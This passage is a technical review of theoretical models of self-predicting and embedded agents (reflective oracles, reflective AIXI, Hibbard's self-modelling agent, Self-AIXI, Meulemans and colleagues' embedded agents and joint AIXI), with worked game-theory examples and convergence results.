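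This procedure is a machine that consults the oracle, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any environment that such a machine can compute. One of these environments always outputs whichever bit the predictor gives a lower probability. An ordinary deterministic predictor would be wrong every time. The reflective predictor learns to give each bit a probability of one half, which is correct because the environment then outputs each bit half the time.

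Reflective AIXI adds actions and rewards. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, whose expected values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(a)-V(b)+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. It takes $a$ if the answer is 1 and $b$ if it is 0. If $a$ brings 20 dollars, worth 1 unit of utility, and $b$ brings 15, worth 0.75, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.625 and the agent takes $a$. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give any answer, and any answer is right. Ties were one reason why Leike and Hutter found that the original AIXI wasn't limit-computable. With a limit-computable oracle, the reflective agent is.

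Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that the Bayesian mixture over all environments computable by machines with the oracle is itself one of those environments, and that a machine with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. The mixture's definition isn't circular, because updating the weights requires its probabilities only for shorter histories, which is also why the gauguine's recursion ended. Since these agents' policies are computable with the oracle, an environment that contains other such agents is in the class and has positive weight, so the agent's beliefs have a grain of truth. Deterministic optimal policies exist, but machines with the oracle typically can't compute them, so the optimal policies they can compute usually have to randomise.

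The agent's hypotheses still take its own next action as an input, so it has no beliefs about what it will do, even though it can model another player that is a copy of itself. Later proposals add these beliefs by using the oracle for the agent's own policy or for its actions and percepts together.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

Suppose two agents of this kind play matching pennies once, knowing the game and each other's programs. Let $g$ be the probability that the first shows heads and $h$ the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability $h$ if it shows heads and $1-h$ if it shows tails, so its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

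$$\frac{h-(1-h)+1}{2}=h.$$

It therefore shows heads if the oracle returns 1 for "is $h$ above one half?" By the same calculation, the second player shows heads if the oracle returns 1 for "is $1-g$ above one half?"

If $h$ were above 0.5, the first player would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails, making $h$ 0. If $h$ were below 0.5, the first would always show tails and the second would always show heads, making $h$ 1. So $h$ must be 0.5, and the same argument gives $g=0.5$. Each player makes a single comparison and has no instruction to randomise, but the oracle's answers make each player show heads or tails with equal probability.

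This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that the choices of such agents form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies its two conditions for their queries. Each player here is an ordinary part of the other's environment, whereas classical game theory needs a list of the players and treats them as special objects with special rules.

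The same result is harder to get when the players have to learn each other's strategies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. They could show that small classes of strategies met this condition, but for decades nobody had a large class that did. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein said that the theorem applied immediately to their class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the earlier paper neither stated this claim quite correctly nor proved it, and they supply the proof.

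In their version, each player knows its own payoffs, sees the other players' moves, and starts with a prior that gives weight to every strategy that a machine with the oracle can compute. From some round onwards, play is close to an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could expect to gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. This result drops the earlier paper's assumption that the players know the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

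Several theorems had suggested that this was impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can have four particular properties at once. One is that every randomising strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which always picks a move that the randomising strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class lacks this property because it contains a strategy that, in round $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th machine on a list would do, so every deterministic machine on the list eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make.

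Dean Foster and Peyton Young objected, more intuitively, that a rational player randomises only if its options have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the oracle can restore the tie. The players' beliefs include machines that sometimes never finish, and the oracle can assign these machines predictions that make the values equal. But the theorem covers only payoffs that a machine can compute. These form a countable set, so a payoff drawn at random from all the real numbers would almost certainly not be one of them.

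### Players who don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the players must also learn what game they are in. Suppose the first player in repeated matching pennies always shows heads, heads, tails in rotation and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each player's prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from its present pattern means zero reward forever. As long as the pattern earns some reward, neither player risks departing from it, so neither learns that the danger isn't real. Both priors give the true environment positive weight, and both players correctly predict what happens if they keep to their patterns.

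Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, which the descendants of the Gödel machine used to choose among coding agents. The agent draws one environment according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Eventually it will act on a hypothesis in which departing from the pattern is safe. If every player does this, then in any computable game the probability that a given player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. The players needn't know at the start that other players exist, and their strategies are limit-computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs.

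Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to one and that a machine with the oracle can calculate them to any precision. The usual Solomonoff prior fails because its weights sum to less than one, so an attempt to draw an environment from it could go on forever.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the agent's present position. If the threat of zero reward forever were real, an agent that tested it would never get reward again, yet it would still count as optimal afterwards because no policy could do better from there. The cautious Bayesian avoids that mistake but sometimes believes in dangers that don't exist. The players also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly to new ones.

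### What a real agent could use

The most serious objection is that nobody knows of a version for agents with finite time and memory. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein hope that their limit-computable construction will lead to practical methods. But a real program would have to stop the search at some point, and would have no way to determine which of its answers were final. In their work on reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors.

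The oracle removes the need for that uncertainty. With ten queries, a machine can narrow down another machine's probability of outputting 1 to within about a thousandth, even if the other machine runs for a billion steps before each move. A weak agent can therefore predict how a stronger one will choose. A weak chess player facing a grandmaster, by contrast, can be confident of losing but can't predict the grandmaster's moves. Taylor's objection about the time a self-model needs also doesn't apply here, because a query takes the same time however long the answer would take to compute.

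Real agents have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. Fallenstein and colleagues defend the idealisation as a way to separate these two problems. A theory of agents with only the second limitation might show which of real agents' difficulties come from being part of the world. This seems a fair defence of the oracle as a tool for analysis, but the idealisation also means that the theory leaves out the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

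Another difficulty is that many reflective oracles exist. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and each must keep left or keep right. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and each has an oracle that produces it. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash even if each is certain of what the other will do. Learning may not help, because different oracles allow different hypotheses. An oracle can assign any predictions to a machine that never finishes, so for any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle lets a machine compute it. An agent with one oracle may therefore assign zero probability to the hypothesis that it faces an agent with a different oracle.

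The convergence theorems assume that all the players share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify for people. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Two programs could also agree on an oracle by running the same search over the same list of queries, if they settled the arbitrary details of the search beforehand. An agent that uses the oracle only to predict its own behaviour and its surroundings doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. It can pick any reflective oracle, and its hypotheses will still include every computable environment.

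## Agents that learn to predict their own behaviour

A reflective version of AIXI can predict a copy of itself but has no beliefs about its own next action. It could form such beliefs by looking for patterns in a record of its own past, much as people learn that they oversleep on Sundays without knowing how their brains work. Bill Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns how well its choices turn out, and Self-AIXI learns which choices it tends to make. Neither agent bases these beliefs on its source code.

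### Learning what an upgrade is worth

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from a planning agent much like AIXI. Hibbard restricts the agent's hypotheses to programs with a fixed amount of memory, because physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits. The agent can then compute its model of the world in finite time, but that time grows exponentially with the length of its history, so any real agent has to approximate.

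An agent that approximates its calculations would often benefit from a faster processor or more memory. But it can't properly value such an upgrade by planning, because it would have to work out what it would do with the extra computing power, and it needs that power to do the calculation. It could simulate its upgraded self slowly, but the result would come too late to be useful.

Hibbard's solution is to replace the simulation with a record of results. After step $t$, the agent looks back at each earlier step $i$ and calculates how well things went from then on:

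$$ov(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

Here $u(h_j)$ is the utility of the history up to step $j$, and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The division makes short records comparable with long ones. The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations, giving an expanded history $h'_t$. It then finds the program $q$ that best explains the expanded history, allowing for length:

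$$q_t=\arg\max_q P(h'_t\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

This program has to predict the agent's values as well as its observations, so it is a model of the agent and the world together. Finally, the agent uses it to predict the value $r$ that would follow each possible action $a$, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

$$v(h_t a)=\sum_r P\big(ov(t+1)=r\mid h'_t a\big)\,r$$

Suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and the agent normally gets a utility of 0.2 per step, so an ordinary action has a value of 0.4. It then buys a faster processor, getting 0.2 at that step and 0.6 at each of the next two. The value of the purchase is $(0.2+0.3+0.15)/0.875$, or about 0.74. The agent can learn from this that processors are worth buying, without working out what it will do with the next one. It needs more than one example, though, because the ordinary action just before the purchase also gets a raised value, 0.56.

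Hibbard's example of such a pattern is computer chess, where a program's rating rises fairly predictably with the number of moves it looks ahead, so one can estimate how well a deeper-searching program will play before building it. In the email exchange *self modeling and motivated value selection*, a correspondent similarly points out that a model far too small to simulate the real world might still predict how extra hardware would affect the agent's score. The model only has to predict one number, which partly answers Taylor's objection that a hypothesis has too little time to reproduce the agent's whole computation.

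The method works less well for an upgrade unlike any that the agent has seen. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard proposes a training period in which the designers force upgrades and damage on the agent so that it can learn their effects. The agent might also learn from other agents, because a short program may explain their improvements and its own in the same way (Hibbard, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, 2015). But a record of upgrades to faster processors is little help in predicting the effects of a new algorithm, and an agent that rewrites itself would often be choosing between new algorithms.

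### Opponents, proofs and what the design leaves out

A stronger opponent may be able to predict the agent. Hibbard ran experiments in which two programs played matching pennies and used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. Each program's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered.

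Hibbard's 2015 agent can therefore choose to act at random. If an opponent predicts every deliberate move, the agent learns that choosing heads or tails is worth 0 and tossing a coin is worth 0.5. It learns this from its losses, whereas the reflective oracle's coin toss followed from a consistency condition. Because of the extra option, he has to split the model in two. One part predicts the world from the move the agent made, since an opponent sees only the move. The other predicts value from the decision to randomise, without the resulting move.

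Hibbard also argued that a finite universe frees agents from Löb's theorem, because a theory about finitely many objects is decidable by a program that checks every case. But in practice, an agent inside the universe couldn't check every case. A system of 300 bits has about $10^{90}$ possible states, as many as there are bits in the universe by the estimate that leaves out gravity. The agent would still have to trust successors whose calculations it can't repeat. Hibbard thought that inaccurate models and slow reasoning were more serious problems than the logical ones.

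Hibbard proves that an agent will keep its original purpose as it changes if it has enough resources to calculate its values exactly. The proof doesn't cover the self-modelling agent, so he suggests estimating the probability of failure instead. The self-modelling agent also isn't fully Bayesian, because it follows only the most probable program. If two programs had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, it would ignore the second. Hibbard names DeepMind's Atari player, which learned the value of moves from game screens and scores, as a practical analogue. But that system didn't predict what it would gain from a larger network, and this kind of prediction is the part of the design that most needs testing.

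### Self-AIXI

AIXI makes a complete plan at every step and discards most of it after the next observation. Game-playing programs such as MuZero save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves their search will choose. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with an agent that searches only one move ahead and relies on predictions of its own later moves.

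Self-AIXI has two Bayesian mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies that the agent might be following. If policy $\pi$ has weight $\omega(\pi)$ after history $h$, the agent predicts that it will take action $a$ with probability

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

and it updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each action. To choose, it compares the values of its possible actions, assuming that afterwards it will behave as $\zeta$ predicts:

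$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q(h,a),\qquad Q(h,a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\Big[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q(hae,a')\Big].$$

Here $e$ is what the agent perceives next, which includes the reward $r$. This formula averages over $a'$, where AIXI's would take the maximum.

In a simple example, a robot plays a game in rounds. It can take seven dollars, which ends the round, or enter a room with two buttons. The red button pays ten dollars and the blue one pays nothing. The robot knows all this, but it is unsure which of two policies it follows. Under the careless policy, it presses either button with equal probability, and under the careful one it always presses red. Under both, it enters the room half the time. The robot gives the careless policy a weight of 0.8 and the careful one 0.2. For simplicity, only the current round's money counts.

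The robot expects to press red with probability $0.8\times0.5+0.2=0.6$, so it values entering at six dollars and would take the seven. In the first two rounds, however, the experimenters put it straight into the room. There it only has to compare ten dollars with nothing, so it presses red. Each press is evidence that it is careful:

| Times the robot has pressed red | Weight of the careful policy | Predicted chance of red | Value of entering |
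|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | $6.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | $6.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | $7.50 |

In the third round the robot has a free choice, and it enters because it has learned that it will do better in the room than it first expected. AIXI would have valued entering at ten dollars from the start, because it assumes all its later choices will be the best ones. In a task with more steps, Self-AIXI could learn to expect a good last choice, then use that expectation to improve the choice before it, and so on back to the beginning.

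### When it becomes as good as AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI in every environment in its class:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\xi(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_\xi(h_{<t})\big]\to 0 .$$

$V^*_\xi$ is the value of AIXI's policy and $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ is the value of Self-AIXI's policy, both calculated under the mixture over environments. The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent will explore well, since AIXI may not.

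One condition is that the policy mixture $\zeta$ contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's actual policy. The ordinary convergence theorem then applies to policies instead of environments, and the agent's predictions of its own actions become accurate. The gain from a single step of improvement must therefore shrink to zero, because if the agent's best action were still much better than the one it predicted, the prediction would be wrong.

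A policy that no single step can improve is usually, but not always, close to the best, so the theorem needs its other condition. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if its shortfall from the best possible value is, on average, not much greater after the worst choice of next action than along its usual path. For example, if the shortfall is at most 5 per cent greater and the discount is 0.9, an agent that can gain less than 0.01 from one step of improvement is within about 0.18 of the best value.

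Without this condition, the robot can learn to predict its behaviour almost perfectly and still never earn the ten dollars. Suppose that the two policies start with equal weights, that nobody puts the robot in the room, and that the careful policy always takes the seven dollars. Only the careless policy ever enters, so if the robot entered, it would conclude that it was careless. It therefore values entering at five dollars and takes the seven. This makes the careful policy its true policy, since the robot always takes the money and would press red if it were in the room. After ten rounds, the careful policy has a weight of 0.999, but the robot still doesn't enter. Like the agent that took five dollars over ten, it has a mistaken belief about an option that it always rejects, so it never gets evidence against that belief.

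Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition fails only for exotic classes. A class of two policies is very small. A larger class would include policies that occasionally enter and then press red, but the prior determines whether these would outweigh the careless ones. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

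Wyeth and colleagues also correct the definition of Self-AIXI. One of the 2023 paper's equations uses the policies' weights from before the action under consideration. By that equation, the robot would value entering at $0.5\times10+0.5\times5=7.50$ dollars in the first round and would enter. They think this version was probably unintended, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. The corrected agent treats its own choice as evidence about what kind of agent it is, which can also lead it to overvalue an action. A chess novice who reasoned this way might copy a grandmaster's sacrifice and expect to follow it up like a grandmaster.

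### A class of policies that contains the agent's own

In 2023 nobody had an interesting class of policies that met the grain-of-truth condition. Adding a mixture to its own list of hypotheses doesn't change its predictions, because averaging a mixture with itself gives the same mixture. But adding Self-AIXI's policy to its own hypotheses fails for the same reason as adding a second AIXI to AIXI's hypotheses.

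Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle. They reuse the class of policies from their results on games, which contains every policy that a machine with the oracle can compute. They show that such a machine can also compute a mixture that gives every policy in the class positive weight. Another machine with the oracle can then estimate the value of each action and use the oracle to pick the best, as reflective AIXI does. This machine computes Self-AIXI's policy, so that policy is already in the class.

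The construction contains a quine. Predicting the next action requires dividing by the probability that the mixture gave to the actions so far. With a Solomonoff-type prior, this ratio causes the same problem as it did for AIXI. The machine that computes the mixture therefore obtains its own source code by the recursion theorem and queries the oracle for the probability that this code gave to the past actions, so it never has to run itself. Self-AIXI learns about its behaviour from experience, but this version of its self-model depends on a program that has access to its own source code.

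With a suitable oracle, the resulting agent is limit-computable. The construction settles the condition that Catt and colleagues left open, but it doesn't show that the agent is sensible off-policy, so the proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI is still incomplete.

### Less planning

Self-AIXI's exact formula still covers every possible future. With two actions and two possible percepts per step, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, ten-step histories, whether the agent averages over its later actions or maximises. But an average is much easier to estimate, because the agent can sample a few hundred futures by drawing its actions from $\zeta$ and take the mean reward, whereas a planner has to find the best action at every branch. The heavy computation is instead in learning the mixture, which in its simplest form means evaluating every candidate policy. Catt and colleagues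 suggest using a large language model as the predictor, though they acknowledge that a predictor that isn't Bayesian would lose the guarantees.

They also tested a small approximation. The baseline was an existing version of AIXI that learns its environment with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many models that predict the next symbol from the last few. It then searches a tree of possible futures, with 500 simulations per move, and chooses actions at random when it plays a simulation out to the end. The self-modelling version replaces these random actions with predictions from a second context tree that learns from the agent's own past actions. Each agent played five simple games for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000:

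| Game | Random actions in simulations | Predicted actions in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-modelling agent did clearly better than the baseline in three games and about equally well in the other two. Catt and colleagues ran each agent only once per game, so some of the difference could be luck. The baseline is also known to reach the best possible score with more data and computation. Both agents used tree search, so the experiment suggests that a self-model can make planning more efficient, but it doesn't test an agent that uses a self-model instead of planning. The convergence theorem probably doesn't apply, since a context tree based only on the last few symbols is unlikely to contain the policy of an agent that uses tree search.

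### Two models that never meet

Self-AIXI updates its weights over policies from its actions and its weights over environments from its percepts, but no single hypothesis covers both its policy and its environment. Suppose the robot watches another robot of the same make, which always presses blue when the room is hot. The robot will learn to predict the other one, but its beliefs about its own policy won't change, because neither mixture can express the idea that both robots run the same program. It also can't represent a single fault that dims the lights and disturbs its own circuits. A policy could include the rule "act erratically when the lights are dim", but the robot would have to learn that rule separately, by observing its own actions.

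Catt and colleagues consider the separation an advantage for safety, because people can examine the self-model on its own and the agent is easier to interpret. But it also means that Self-AIXI is still what Demski and Garrabrant call a dualistic agent, like AIXI. Hibbard's 2014 agent doesn't have this division, since one program predicts both its observations and its values, but that program doesn't need to predict the agent's actions. To learn about itself by watching its twin, an agent would need hypotheses that predict its actions and percepts together.

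## An agent with one model of itself and the world together

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed an agent that models itself and the world together. Each of its hypotheses, which they call universes, gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions and percepts, so it describes the agent along with everything around it, including any other agents and how they learn. The agent keeps a single set of weights over universes and updates it twice per step, once when it acts and once when it perceives the result.

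Let $w(\lambda\mid h)$ be the weight of universe $\lambda$ after history $h$. The agent predicts its next action $a$, takes an action, and updates:

$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h),\qquad w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

It then does the same for the percept $e$, starting from the new weights:

$$\rho(e\mid ha)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\lambda(e\mid ha),\qquad w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\frac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}$$

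The first prediction, $\rho(a\mid h)$, is the self-model. The second, $\rho(e\mid ha)$, is the environment model.

Suppose a robot watches another robot of the same make and considers two universes equally likely. In one, both robots have a fault that makes them press blue 90 per cent of the time when the room is hot. In the other, they press blue in a hot room only 10 per cent of the time. When the robot sees its twin press blue in a hot room, the weight it gives the faulty universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability that it will press blue itself rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the robot then presses red itself in a hot room, the weight of the faulty universe falls back to 0.5, and it expects its twin to press blue only half the time. Self-AIXI, which keeps separate weights for its policy and its environment, would have changed only one set of weights each time.

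### Choosing an action

The self-model predicts what the agent will do, but the agent still has to decide. Meulemans and colleagues have it replace the self-model with a policy $\pi$ of its choice and keep the environment model:

$$\rho^\pi(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\rho(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. The embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under $\rho^\pi$. Calculating it doesn't involve the self-model, although the self-model will come to predict the policy correctly if the mixture has a grain of truth.

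The environment model still depends on the agent's beliefs about itself, because choosing an action changes the weights of the universes. Suppose the agent plays one round of the earlier game of cooperating or defecting, known as the prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the other player being an exact copy, which would make the same choice. Otherwise the two choices are independent, and each player is as likely to cooperate as to defect. That makes four universes:

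| Universe | Weight before acting | Weight if the agent cooperates | Weight if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |

The expected payoff is $0.9\times3+0.1\times0=2.7$ for cooperating and $0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4$ for defecting, so the agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues say such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

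They also measure how strongly a universe links the agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

The linked prior gives "both cooperate" a probability of 0.45, while an agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would give it only 0.25. The second agent's prediction loss for this outcome would therefore be higher by $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85 bits. When the two players choose differently, the linked prior's loss is higher by about 2.3 bits. Averaged over the agent's own prior, linking lowers the loss by about half a bit, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that this average reduction is never negative. If the prior has no such links, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an agent of the older kind.

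### Why a causal decision theorist would defect

The agent's choice doesn't affect the other player's in any of the four universes. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, therefore recommends defecting. In this setting, it amounts to updating the weights in response to percepts but not to the agent's own action. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. Defecting is better whatever the probability, because if the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating earns $3p$ on average and defecting earns $1+4p$.

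The embedded agent instead follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link between the two choices is informational, not causal. They argue that such links are common because agents often share an origin, such as a base model used by several AI systems, or independently arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. An agent that ignores these links predicts less accurately. Meulemans and colleagues also chose evidential reasoning because it allows new forms of cooperation, and because current language models estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily support calculations about interventions.

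A causal decision theorist can accept that the other player will probably match the agent's choice and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, so the point about prediction doesn't settle the dispute. Compatibility with language models is a matter of convenience. The strongest argument for evidential reasoning is that two evidential copies get 3 points each, while two causal copies get 1 each. But treating one's choice as evidence also led the chess novice in the previous section to copy a grandmaster's sacrifice, so whether it helps depends on whether the believed link between choice and outcome is real.

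### Two copies that don't know they are copies

The agent can also learn that the other player is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 in place of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Each player cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates to earn goodwill. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and the remaining probability to it being an independent draw from a large class of deterministic policies. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once a player's probability that the other is a copy exceeds 1/2.

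Since the two agents are in fact identical, their moves always match. Let $m_k$ be the probability that an unrelated player would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against a player who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that the other player is a copy rises from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.45 and then 0.56, so the players defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If the other player were instead an unrelated policy that kept defecting, the agent would lose one point in the fourth round, rule out the copy hypothesis and return to defecting. With $\alpha$ still at 0.2, if at least a quarter of unrelated players would defect forever, the probability never passes one half and the players never cooperate.

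The outcome depends heavily on $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues defend a large value on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents needs a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. If each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a Solomonoff prior gives the copies about $2^{1000}$ times the probability. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously before any evidence arrives, but it is less useful for agents that are similar but not identical, because the description must also specify where they differ.

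### A new kind of equilibrium

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either player would do better by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is an embedded best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games if they see each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and give every history a positive probability.

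The definition constrains players' beliefs about only the moves they make. A player may believe anything about the moves it avoids, including that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster. In the more general case where players also have to learn the payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Convergence to such an equilibrium is therefore very weak evidence that the agents do well.

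Under the stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, all players judge possible deviations by one shared distribution over how their policies might depend on each other. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a distribution with no dependence, and mutual cooperation is one for a distribution in which the players are copies. In repeated games, the agents come close to an embedded equilibrium if they all use the same mixture. This is a demanding condition, but two copies with the same prior meet it.

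An agent of the older kind can also learn to cooperate with its copy if its hypotheses include an environment that repeats its move. The mathematics is nearly the same as for the embedded agent, but the older agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues think that a high prior for such an environment would be hard to justify, whereas the embedded agent assigns a high prior to a world with two copies because that world is simple.

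### When the agent is certain of its own action

An embedded agent may become certain that it will cooperate. It then needs the probability that the other player would cooperate if it defected, which it calculates as

$$\rho(\text{other cooperates}\mid\text{agent defects})=\frac{\rho(\text{agent defects and other cooperates})}{\rho(\text{agent defects})}=\frac{0}{0}.$$

One could replace the certainty with a small doubt $\varepsilon$ and let it shrink to zero, but the agent's choice then depends on what it believes happens in the unlikely case. Suppose both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Given that the agent defects, the other player certainly defects too, so defecting earns 1 point and the agent prefers to cooperate for 3. Suppose instead that, with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent defects and the other player cooperates.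 Defecting then earns 5 points, so the agent prefers to defect. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both sets of beliefs approach the same certainty that both players will cooperate, but the agent still prefers to cooperate under the first and defect under the second.

Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to contain a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it gives every finite history and every possible next action a positive probability, so the fraction is always defined. Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are random is enough to meet this requirement.

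The requirement doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It gives a weight of 0.999 to a universe in which it always takes the five and the bills are worth their face value, and 0.001 to a universe in which its choice is random and either bill pays a random amount between nothing and eight dollars, four on average. The first universe gives taking the ten no probability, so when the agent imagines taking it, only the second universe remains. The agent therefore values the ten at four dollars and takes the five, and each time it does, the weight of the first universe rises. The proof-based agent made the same choice for a different reason. Here the mistake comes from a poor class of hypotheses, and adding a third universe in which the agent sometimes takes the ten and gets ten dollars could correct it.

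### Joint AIXI and the sequence it can't learn

All of the convergence results need a grain of truth, which is harder to provide here than for an ordinary predictor. The true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior changes its policy, which changes the universe that the prior has to include. The simplest attempt uses a Solomonoff prior over complete sequences of actions and percepts, and plans optimally with the resulting environment model. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls this agent joint AIXI. Like AIXI, it is outside its own hypothesis class because its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and its optimal policy isn't.

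Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a simple environment when its actions aren't simple. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's action as its percept. AIXI receives its actions as inputs and only has to predict the percepts. If the program "repeat the action" is 10 bits long, AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least $2^{-10}$, however long the sequence, so its total loss is at most 10 bits. In joint AIXI's mixture, each hypothesis also has to generate the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, the probability this mixture gives to the correct percepts falls to zero, so the total loss grows without limit.

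Such a sequence of actions can't be computable. The theorem shows that one exists, which is like letting an adversary choose the actions, but in a real run joint AIXI chooses its own. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce such a sequence, so it may still behave well in reasonable environments.

To prevent this failure, one can rescale the probabilities that a Solomonoff mixture gives to the next symbol so that they add up to one. They usually add up to less because some programs stop producing output. If the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.1, dividing both by 0.7 gives 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction, the mixture eventually predicts any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are. Whether this also holds for environments with randomness is an open question, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

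Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that updates the weights of its universes only on percepts. It learns every environment that AIXI's mixture learns, up to a fixed extra loss. They suggest that it gives some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but updates those weights by causal standards.

### Repairing the hypothesis class with a reflective oracle

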